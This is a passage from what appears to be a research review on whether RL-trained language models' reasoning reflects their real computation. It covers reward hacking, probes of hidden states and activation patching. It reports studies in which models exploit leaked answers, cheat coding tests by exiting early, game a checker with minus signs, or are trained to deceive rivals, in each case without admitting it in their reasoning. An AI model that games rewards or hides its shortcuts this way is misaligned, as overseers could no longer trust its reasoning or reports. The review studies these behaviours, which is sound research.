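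Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model can learn to admit such influences. Their prompts contained cues that pointed to wrong answers, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and RL rewarded those answers. Before RL, they trained some models to acknowledge when a cue had influenced them, using different cues from those in the RL stage. Siegel (2025) reports in *Beyond the Black Box* that this raised the rate of admission from 11% to 94%. Only 6% of responses from the models trained this way exploited a cue without admitting it.

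So a model rewarded for its final answers can still admit to using a shortcut. If it already tends to mention the cue, its rewarded responses will contain such admissions, and RL will reinforce them along with everything else.

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes a similar drift in models given test-time instructions that conflicted with what RL had rewarded. As training went on, an evaluator model rated their reasoning as less genuine and more motivated, meaning that it argued for conclusions they already favoured. Here too, the training put no direct pressure on the reasoning.

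### Shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out

A model has more reason to use a leaked answer than a professor's opinion, because the leaked answer is always right. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. For comparison, they trained other models on the same problems without the leak.

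One problem asks how many ways a student can arrange seven books under certain restrictions. In its reasoning, the trained model calculates 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 and gives the result as 48. The product is 96, but 48 is the correct answer to the problem and appeared in an ID in the prompt. The reasoning doesn't mention the ID.

To detect such cases, Wang and colleagues made the model answer at several points in its reasoning and plotted the average reward against the fraction of the reasoning completed. Their score, TRACE, is the area under this curve. A model that can earn the reward almost immediately scores close to 1, and one that needs all its reasoning scores close to 0. The score rose sharply once a model began to exploit the leak and stayed low in the comparison model. This is good evidence that RL can make a model settle on its answer earlier, because the two runs differed only in the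 leak.

Reading the reasoning detected the shortcut less reliably than TRACE did. In a test with a 3B model, TRACE reached an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms) near 1.0. A 72B model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7 and relied mostly on spotting logical errors.

In other runs, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The models learned to put a minus sign in front of their result without changing their reasoning, so the written reasoning visibly contradicted the final answer. This is one of the clearest examples of RL adding an output habit when the reasoning supports a different answer.

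However, it doesn't show that the reasoning stayed sound. On the book problem, the model derived 115,200 and answered −115,200. Any response with a minus sign gets full reward, so once the model reliably includes one, training no longer favours correct derivations over incorrect ones.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, saw signs that a KL penalty may help hide a shortcut, although it might be expected to protect the reasoning by keeping it close to the starting model's. Working at the UK government's AI Security Institute, they trained open models on programming problems with tests that the models could cheat, for example by making the program exit early.

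In some runs, the model tried to solve the problem properly in its reasoning and then submitted code that cheated. The researchers compared two runs of Olmo-7B that differed only in the weight of the KL penalty. Both learned to cheat at similar rates, but the reasoning was unfaithful substantially more often with a weight of 0.02 than with no penalty. The researchers report the same pattern for Olmo-32B. In the Olmo-7B runs, the prompt told the model that its reasoning must match its output.

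The penalty's design may explain why cheating goes unmentioned. The starting model normally reasons about algorithms, so a long, open discussion of how to cheat would be penalised much more than a few lines of cheating code. Golechha and colleagues suggest that unmentioned cheating might also reflect more memorisation.

The researchers explicitly do not claim that the KL penalty causes unfaithful reasoning, because they hadn't repeated the runs with other random seeds. The penalty doesn't seem to be necessary for unfaithful reasoning either. In another of their experiments, apparently run without the penalty, Olmo-32B cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning.

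### A guess that later reasoning checks

An early answer can be tentative. A person may suspect that the answer is C, work through the problem to make sure, and confirm C. If forced to answer early, they would say C at every step, even though they were using the work to check their answer.

RL might encourage models to choose an answer before writing the reasoning for it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that guessing and verifying is a rational strategy when the reward depends only on the final answer. A correct guess that passes a check gets the same reward as a full derivation, while giving up gets none.

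Thorough checking can leave most answers unchanged. Suppose a model's first guess is right on 70 of 100 questions, and its later reasoning checks all 100 guesses and corrects 25 of the 30 mistakes. The answer changes on only 25% of the questions, less than the 32% that Datta and colleagues found, but accuracy rises from 70% to 95%.

There is some direct evidence of real checking. Boppana and colleagues counted how often DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation on MMLU questions. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and such moments made up 2.0% of the steps. In the other responses they made up 4.5%. If they were only a mannerism picked up in training, they should be about equally common in both. (The timing is less tidy, since a reconsideration didn't reliably come just before or after a change in the probe's reading.)

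As the model worked through the choices on a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that was right for Python 2. The model's reasoning then changed to account for the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed too. If the researchers had stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence, they would have recorded an early decision that the model could still reverse.

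### Telling checking from rationalising

When a model's early answer is right, reasoning that checks it and reasoning that rationalises it look alike. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the early answer is wrong or where they can change it.

| Test | If the reasoning checks the answer | If it rationalises the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compare right and wrong early answers | Wrong ones change more often | Both rarely change |
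| Plant a wrong answer in the prompt | The model usually rejects it | The reasoning ends at the planted answer |
| Insert a failed check into the reasoning | The answer changes | The answer stays |
| Switch the rewarded cue but keep the facts | The facts count the same way | The facts count the opposite way |

Ordinary maths problems pass the first test. Qwen3-4B gained 60 points from reasoning, so it must have replaced far more wrong early answers than right ones. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) offer a way to make this comparison for each response. They call a response a rescue if the right answer isn't leading at first but leads at the end, and an escape if the right answer leads at first and then loses its lead. Among the sixteen models they studied, those with similar accuracy could differ considerably in how they succeeded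 and failed.

Their method lets the model continue from each point many times and counts the answers it reaches, instead of forcing an answer. If a model reliably works out the right answer, most continuations from the start would reach it, even if the model hadn't yet chosen anything. Forcing an answer is therefore better for detecting an early choice, while sampling continuations is better for showing whether a particular step changed the answer the model was likely to reach.

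The models trained on leaked answers fail the second test, since they tended to get the problem wrong when Wang and colleagues replaced the ID with an incorrect one. The loan model fails the fourth, since it treated the same deficit as minor or serious depending on nationality. The third test is the most direct, but Li and colleagues ran only a weak version of it by replacing steps with unrelated text. A strong version would need replacement steps that give evidence against the model's answer.

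These results may differ because checking the early answer increased the reward in only one case. The leaked ID was correct on every training problem, so checking it could not increase the reward. An ordinary first guess is often wrong, so a model gets more reward if it catches its mistakes. If this is right, RL should teach models to check early answers that are unreliable and to defend those that always earn the reward, such as a recalled 48 on the mislabelled triangle problem.

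Researchers could test this by leaking answers that are always right in one training run and right only half the time in another. After training, they would plant wrong answers in new problems and compare how often each model rejected them. Running the same test on the starting model would show whether RL had taught the model to check answers or only preserved that behavior.

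## What probes recover from hidden states

Cutting or altering a model's reasoning shows what its answer depends on, but not whether the model worked out a different answer it never wrote. Researchers look for such answers in the model's hidden states, usually with probes.

### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability with the function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula:

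$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

To train a probe, researchers run the language model on problems with known answers and save the hidden states from one layer and one token position. They then adjust *w* and *b*, leaving the language model unchanged, until the probabilities fit the known answers as well as possible.

A hidden state can contain thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred problems can easily fit accidental patterns. To guard against this, Villuri and colleagues used 30 proof structures, each written out for 20 topics. They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each structure had been held out once. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, because picking the layer that does best on the test problems would inflate the score.

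The main measure is AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives three valid conclusions scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two invalid ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The valid conclusion scores higher in five of the six possible valid-invalid pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters. With a cut-off of 0.1, this probe would call all five conclusions valid and be right about three of them, but its AUC would still be 0.83.

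### Early evidence of latent knowledge

An early version of the claim that models know more than they say comes from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe without any labels. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", it takes one hidden state from a version answered "Yes" and another from a version answered "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" state from the first and the average "No" state from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. The probe then gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training minimises

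$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe could otherwise output 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, and the models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time. When the researchers moved the cut-off for the models' answers so that each answer came up equally often, the models' accuracy rose to 67.2%, which closed slightly more than half of the gap.

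Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that a prompt can change a model's answers without removing the information a probe relies on.

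However, any property that differs between the two versions of a question can satisfy the training rule, whether or not it relates to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the most prominent such property may not be knowledge. The rule also doesn't determine which side of the cut-off means "Yes", so the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

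Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained supervised probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. Their main finding was that a probe's performance depends on which token it reads. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the token that stated the answer. The best method using only output probabilities reached 0.75.

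They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. In some cases, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on questions the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. But a probe trained on one kind of task rarely did better than output probabilities on another, so it wasn't detecting a general signal of truth.

### How researchers computed the 40% gap

A probe that detects errors may only be detecting uncertainty, because a model can represent an answer as doubtful without representing the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) address this in *Inside-Out* by testing whether a score ranks right answers above wrong ones for the same question.

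Researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They paired each correct answer with each incorrect one and measured *K*, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, a question about which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, had two distinct correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs.

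| Score | Pairs ranked correctly | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Gekhman and colleagues averaged *K* over the questions and compared the probe with the best of the three output scores. They report the gap as a relative difference, so if the best output score ranked 50% of pairs correctly and the probe ranked 70%, the gap would be 40%. The average gap in their study was also 40%, and it ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

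A bias towards calling everything true can't explain this gap, because *K* compares answers to the same question and doesn't change when a constant is added to all their scores. A bias towards particular strings, such as a common company name, could explain some of it. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers trained the probe on labelled answers but used the output scores unchanged. They define hidden knowledge as requiring the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but they tested only three such scores.

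In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. RL on final answers would have no correct answer to reinforce there. But the probe can rank an answer first without giving it a high probability. In the Volvo example, it gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", only a 46.5% chance of being correct.

### Whether the probe does the sum

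A probe might also work out the answer itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, consider this possibility for additions such as 652 + 185. They gave 800 such problems to Gemma 2 2B, chosen so that it got about half wrong, and read its hidden states at the equals sign. In the late layers, probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time, so they must have been right on roughly 80% or more of the problems the model got wrong.

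But the hidden states also contain the two numbers to be added, and a flexible enough probe could learn to add them. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained small neural-network probes on layer 5, which read the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If probes could do the addition, they should also have predicted the sum at that layer, but they could predict it reliably only at much later layers.

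This makes it unlikely that the probe does all the arithmetic itself. Later layers may still represent the digits in a form that is easier to add, and the first digit of a sum requires only a rough estimate of its size. The pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku that put 36 + 59 at about 92 would get the first digit right. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, and say their evidence doesn't establish that the model has a clean internal representation of the correct answer.

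The probes also detected wrong addition steps in written reasoning with about 85% accuracy, but asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 12% of the real errors.

### A model that answers YES to everything

Villuri and colleagues examine where a model loses a correct verdict. Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES, but a probe at layer 18 recovered the correct verdict with an AUC of 0.964.

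A high score like this could come from the wording of the conclusions. For example, if the premises implied that an application builds and a module passes its tests, the single edit that made a conclusion false might swap "application" and "module". Counting the words that a conclusion shared with the premises gave an AUC of 0.759, well above chance. When the researchers removed the premises and trained a new probe on the same model, it still scored 0.817, which means that much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion was by itself.

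The probe without premises scored 0.933 when the edit was a negation, but only 0.592 when the edit swapped the roles of two things in a sentence. With the premises, the score on role swaps was 0.915, so these edits give the best evidence that the model had related the conclusion to the premises.

The model's own answer comes from a very similar calculation. The margin between YES and NO at the answer slot is

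$$m = u \cdot h_L$$

where *h*<sub>L</sub> is the final hidden state and *u* is the difference between the output vectors for the two words. In effect, the model has a built-in linear probe with a cut-off of zero, and in Qwen3-0.6B every margin was above that cut-off.

The researchers repeated the measurements on two larger models from the same family.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
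| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy when the model must choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy when the model writes freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The gap between the probe and the margin almost disappears in the larger models. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when writing freely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, as the instruction required. Its hidden states still contained the verdict, and its threshold was good.

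### Three regimes

The probe and the margin together separate miscalibration from concealment and absence, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Regime | Probe | Margin | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUC | High AUC | Moving the cut-off |
| Concealed | High AUC | AUC near 0.5 | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low AUC | Low AUC | Nothing that reads the existing states linearly |

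Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated on the logic problems, with a small concealed part (the 0.076 difference between probe and margin). "Concealed" means that the verdict lies along a direction that the model's output vectors don't measure, not that the model intends to hide it.

Villuri and colleagues used the ant-on-a-grid task to check that their method doesn't find knowledge everywhere. The prompt lists the ant's moves and proposes a final position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone didn't indicate whether it was correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. Neither measure found much on longer paths, but on paths of two or three moves the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587. The model had apparently worked out part of the answer on these short paths, and more than half of what the probe could find was missing from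 the margin.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe can fail on information that is present in another form, so "absent" means only that a linear probe did not find it. In the addition experiment, a probe that treated the digit as a position on a line failed at every layer, while one that treated it as an angle on a circle did about as well as a neural network.

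### Repairing the threshold

The researchers always tested the fitted cut-off on a proof structure they hadn't used to fit it, so the 0.6B model's rise to 81% didn't come from fitting the test problems. Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of the cut-off and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The order of the margins changed much less (their rank correlation with the originals was 0.79). So the examples seem to have helped mainly by correcting the bias towards YES, and much less by improving the model's logic. When the model could reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy reached 90.2%, which was higher than after moving the cut-off. Writing out the reasoning probably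 added computation.

Across 90 combinations of prompt and model, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A cut-off fitted to one wording may therefore work badly with another. Adjusting the cut-off also can't repair every failure. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the letters A and B, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but swapped the letters.

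The bias towards YES resembles the habit *h* in the toy model of the triangle problem, but it didn't start with preference training, since the 0.6B base model already had it. It's unclear whether later training made it worse, because the trained model ranked conclusions badly when the researchers gave it the base model's prompt.

The repair also works only if the bias is similar across problems. A memorised 48 would favour the wrong answer on only one problem, so no single cut-off could correct it without affecting the other problems.

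### Two offsets for three answers

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, found the same kind of failure with three possible answers: true, false and unknown. They scored each answer by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. On logic problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000 and was right a third of the time. A probe at the answer slot was right 83.0% of the time.

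Their correction adds a fixed offset to the score of each answer. One offset can stay at zero, which leaves two numbers to fit. They chose the two numbers that made the three answers come up equally often on a separate set of problems, without using the correct labels. This is how it changed the result for one problem whose correct answer is "true":

| | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
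| Score before the correction | −5.89 | −6.18 | −3.49 |
| Amount added | +3.25 | +1.55 | 0 |
| Score after the correction | −2.64 | −4.63 | −3.49 |

These offsets raised accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2%, fixing 371 answers and making 102 correct ones wrong. They can be fitted with as few as 25 unlabelled problems, so they can't have taught the model any logic.

A more even mix of answers doesn't explain the gain either. Yan and colleagues shuffled the corrected answers among the problems, so each answer appeared as often as before but was no longer matched to its problem. On natural-language logic problems that a simple word-based classifier got wrong, the real corrected answers were about 30 points more accurate than the shuffled ones.

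The base models showed the same collapse before any instruction tuning, which is further evidence that reward isn't needed to produce it. The correction didn't reliably improve two Pythia models, or Qwen3.5-9B on a benchmark where it was already 63.8% accurate.

Yan and colleagues describe these failures as masking "intact internal logic", but that is too strong for a model that is right 60% of the time after correction. The offsets closed only about half of the accuracy gap between the original answers and the probe. The correction also assumes that each answer is equally common, which was true of all the test sets. It would be less reliable for someone who didn't know the true proportions.

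### Whether latent support is stable

Even a correct answer may rest on hidden states that change a lot when someone rewords the question. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested this in 16 models with 4,411 facts and maths problems, varying the wording, format, context and language of each question.

For each item, they measured how far the hidden state moved from its position for the original question, after removing the shift that a given change causes in all items. They divided this movement by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. The stability score is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the average of these ratios. A score of 0.5 means that rewording the question moves the hidden state as far as switching to a different fact does.

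Stability scores were often low. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41 on factual questions, and a score of 0.41 means that an item moved about 1.4 times the typical distance between two facts. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Qwen2.5-32B was more accurate than the 14B version (81.1% compared with 78.4%) but less stable (0.480 compared with 0.545).

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right on 83.8% of new variations of the more stable questions and 66.3% of the less stable ones, counting only questions it had answered correctly in their original form. Some of this difference may come from the type of question. Once Shi and colleagues accounted for the model, the type of fact and the kind of change, adding the movement of the hidden state improved the AUC for predicting a changed answer by only 0.012.

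The result still matters for claims about latent knowledge. If a probe recovers the right answer for only one wording of a question, it may have found something closer to a memorised response than to a fact or method the model can use generally. Rewording the question is an easy way to check this.

### Controls for a probing claim

Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how accurate it can be by fitting chance patterns. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses this control, and also replaces the hidden states with random numbers and runs the probe on the untrained model to measure what was decodable before training. In Yan and colleagues' study, probes with randomised labels stayed near the one-in-three accuracy expected from guessing.

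A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with what can be predicted from the visible text alone. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier given ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, matched or beat the probes at predicting which conclusions were correct. With carefully checked labels, the classifier scored 0.947 on the 4B model's answers, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models' wrong answers were often fragments, which can be recognized without looking inside the model.

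A probe's predictions may also reflect how hard the problem is. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a probe to predict from four tokens of reasoning whether Qwen3-8B would solve a maths problem. It reached an AUC of 0.84, which David interprets as an early internal assessment of success. But the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting success from that grouping alone would give an AUC of about 0.77. Within the groups, the probe's AUC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. Its predictions therefore depended on more than the split between easy and hard, though finer differences in difficulty could also explain this.

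Before claiming that the output has lost information, researchers should train a decoder on the output scores too. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why with an example. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model's score for 0 is always 0, and its score for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so the model always answers 0. A probe on its hidden states could correct every error, but so could a decoder trained on the output scores, because the score for 1 differs depending on the right answer.

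A fair comparison used Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall which of six listed tasks belonged to a given name. On the questions the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder trained on the hidden states had no detectable advantage over one trained on the output scores. With only 193 errors, a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed.

A different problem arises when two labels always agree in a probe's training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used RL to train Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The reward favoured telling an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. The trained model gave rivals the false bit every time. A probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

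It would be easy to conclude that RL had taught the model to hide the truth. But with allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned to read either. With rivals they are opposites, and a probe that reads the rewarded answer will get the truth backwards. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. (It also had about twice as many examples.)

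Retraining a probe for each condition can also create false differences. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each version had AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The same problem affects comparisons of a model before and after RL, so they should include results from both kinds of probe.

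### Decodable and used

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input that has no effect on the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes more generally that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains one way this happens. In a limited sample, even directions that the network doesn't use will correlate slightly with the target by chance. A probe with no penalty on its weights can exploit these correlations and predict well, but changing the hidden state along its direction doesn't change the output as expected. The paper recommends choosing the penalty that makes such interventions work best. A probe's accuracy also may not show which layer has the most influence.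 In an experiment on Chameleon-7B, described in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe did equally well at every layer, although interventions at layer 5 had the largest effect.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the answer changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-1.4B's hidden state away from the answer the model had given and towards the one their probe had read. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. The direction clearly matters, but the push was half as long as the hidden state, and a change that large can produce an answer in a way the model doesn't normally use.

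Shi and colleagues copied hidden states between questions, which avoided the need for an artificial direction. They took the state just before the answer to the original question and put it into the model as it processed a reworded version. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% for a state from a different question of the same type. Around the middle of the model, the two kinds of state recovered it about equally often (38% and 36%). The late states evidently affect the answer, but by that point the model may have little left to do except output it.

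Deleting information from a model's hidden states tests whether the model needs it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that deleted what probes had found and measured the effect on the model's task performance. A probe's accuracy in reading a property didn't reliably predict how much the task depended on that property. In *Reason to Rote*, a deletion of this kind also weakened the memorised wrong answers, which is good evidence that the model used the correct intermediate result.

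## Changes inside the model after reinforcement learning

Researchers can find out what reinforcement learning (RL) contributed to a model's hidden states by probing snapshots from both before and after RL, or by moving parts of one snapshot into the other and checking whether and how the answer changes.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another run, at the same layer and token position. If the answer changes, the copied state contains something that affects it.

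Suppose a model correctly answers B to a question but switches to D when the user suggests D. Let Δ be the logit for B minus the logit for D. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, score a patch from the first run into the second by

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

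If Δ is 4 without the user's opinion and −2 with it, the opinion lowers Δ by 6. A patch that raises Δ to 1 reverses 3 of those 6 points, so the recovery is 0.5. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the original preference scores 1.

Researchers can also patch a single component of a layer. The main components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the hidden state at one token.

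Patching also works between snapshots if both are given the same prompt and encode information in the same way. A failed patch doesn't prove that the information was missing, because the two snapshots may encode it differently.

### A circuit for recalling leaked answers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* applies these methods to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a snapshot of it that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. The researchers suspected that this training had triggered recall of leaked benchmark problems. They treated a question as leaked if the original model got it wrong and the trained one got it right, and took most of these questions from MATH-500 and MinervaMath. Their controls were LiveMathBench, which was too new to have leaked, and two models that showed no signs of having memorised the problems, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

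The first clue was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. As training with wrong labels went on, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose.

The researchers then patched activations from the trained Qwen model into the original and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Patching MLPs recovered much more than patching attention heads. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, recovery was very low throughout.

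From this and other measurements, they describe a circuit with two parts. The MLPs in layers 18–20, which they call the Functional Anchor, trigger recall of the stored answer. The layers from 21 on, the Structural Adapters, reshape the hidden states to accommodate it. The hidden states for leaked questions diverged fastest from those for other questions in layers 18–20, and a probe distinguished the two kinds of question best at layer 20. Patching alone wouldn't have singled out these layers, since patching earlier layers worked about as well.

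One leaked problem had the answer 4. In a response that got it right, the MLP at layer 19 gave an early signal and the one at layer 23 strongly promoted "4". In a response that wrongly answered 3, the MLPs at layers 23–25 still promoted "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker. So the stored answer could be active inside the model even when the model gave a different answer.

The researchers tested the circuit by replacing some of the trained model's weights with the original ones. The table shows accuracy on the leaked MinervaMath questions.

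| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained model | 88% |
| Trained model, MLPs in layers 18–20 reset | 72% |
| Trained model, MLPs in layers 21–22 reset | 78% |
| Original model with trained layers 18–22 | 46% |
| Original model | 50% |

Resetting three layers removed 16 points of a 38-point gain, so RL's changes to those layers matter. But transplanting all five trained layers into the original model produced no gain. The improvement in recall must therefore also depend on changes elsewhere in the network.

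On MATH-500 questions that the original model had got wrong, resetting layers 18–20 lowered accuracy from 98% to 86%. Yet the original model scored 78% on these same questions, so many of its first failures may have been due to chance or bad formatting. If so, later success on them isn't good evidence of recall.

The researchers also steered recall by turning ten neurons per layer up or down. At layer 18, turning them down lowered accuracy on the leaked benchmarks by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. The steering had no consistent effect on unleaked problems. The researchers had favoured neurons whose output matched the tokens of the correct answer, but if turning these up had simply supplied the answer, it should have helped on unleaked problems too.

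A more selective version dampened the neurons only when a probe classified a problem as leaked. It intervened on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had answered wrong before RL and right after it, and the model's answers to 19 of the 128 became wrong again. It left accuracy unchanged on three newer benchmarks and lowered it by one point on a fourth.

This is the most direct support so far for the selection account, since RL seems to have strengthened a recall route that the original model already had. The intervention undid only 15% of the new successes, though, so much of the gain could come from formatting or other useful habits. The study also doesn't test whether the answer the model derived differed from the one it recalled. The recalled answers were correct, unlike the answer of 48 in the triangle problem.

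### A correctness signal in a small arithmetic model

RL could also weaken the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, looked for this in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model played Countdown, which requires combining three or four numbers into an equation that equals a target. After imitation training, its accuracy on a small test set rose from 28.6% to 53.5% over 100 steps of RL that rewarded correct equations.

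RL made the correctness of the answer easier to predict at the end of the written reasoning, where a probe's AUC rose from 0.912 to 0.982. The AUC fell slightly at tokens where the model expressed confidence, as in "this works", and stayed at 0.562 at random tokens. By the end of the reasoning, the model has often written out and checked its equation, so the probe may partly be reading the result of that check.

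The model often gave several answers in one response. In 490 responses, it started with a correct equation and ended with a wrong one. A probe read just before each answer averaged 0.856 for the correct one and 0.154 for the wrong one. When both answers were wrong, the last score was 0.088. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the model had not retained the correct answer internally when it gave the wrong one.

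The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The probe was trained to predict whether the *next* answer would be correct, so it couldn't detect whether the model still represented the first one as correct. A score of 0.154 means that the hidden state already indicated the next answer was probably wrong, yet the model went on to write it. The result is evidence that the model didn't preserve a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the model lacked latent knowledge of the error.

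The model may not have used this signal. Pushing its hidden states along the probe's direction changed accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the reward, accuracy fell by 22 to 25 points, as the model adopted stylistic features that the probe had associated with correct answers.

These results all come from RL with a reliable check, so they don't rule out the possibility that wrong labels damage the computation. They do show that rewarding final answers doesn't necessarily erase the model's internal information about correctness.

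### Deciding whether to speak

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, compared Qwen3-8B with two versions they had trained with GRPO. The model followed a group conversation and decided at a given moment whether to speak or stay silent. One version was rewarded for correct decisions. The other got a bonus if its correct decision also depended on its reasoning, meaning that it would have decided differently with the reasoning cut short. (The "base" model here had already been through instruction tuning, so the comparison isolates only this last round of RL.)

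Before the base model began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the conversation's text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. In a version trained by imitation to decide without reasoning, a probe reached 0.997 from the start. So the base model seems to have reached its decision while writing its reasoning, although the final probe could also have read the decision from the finished text.

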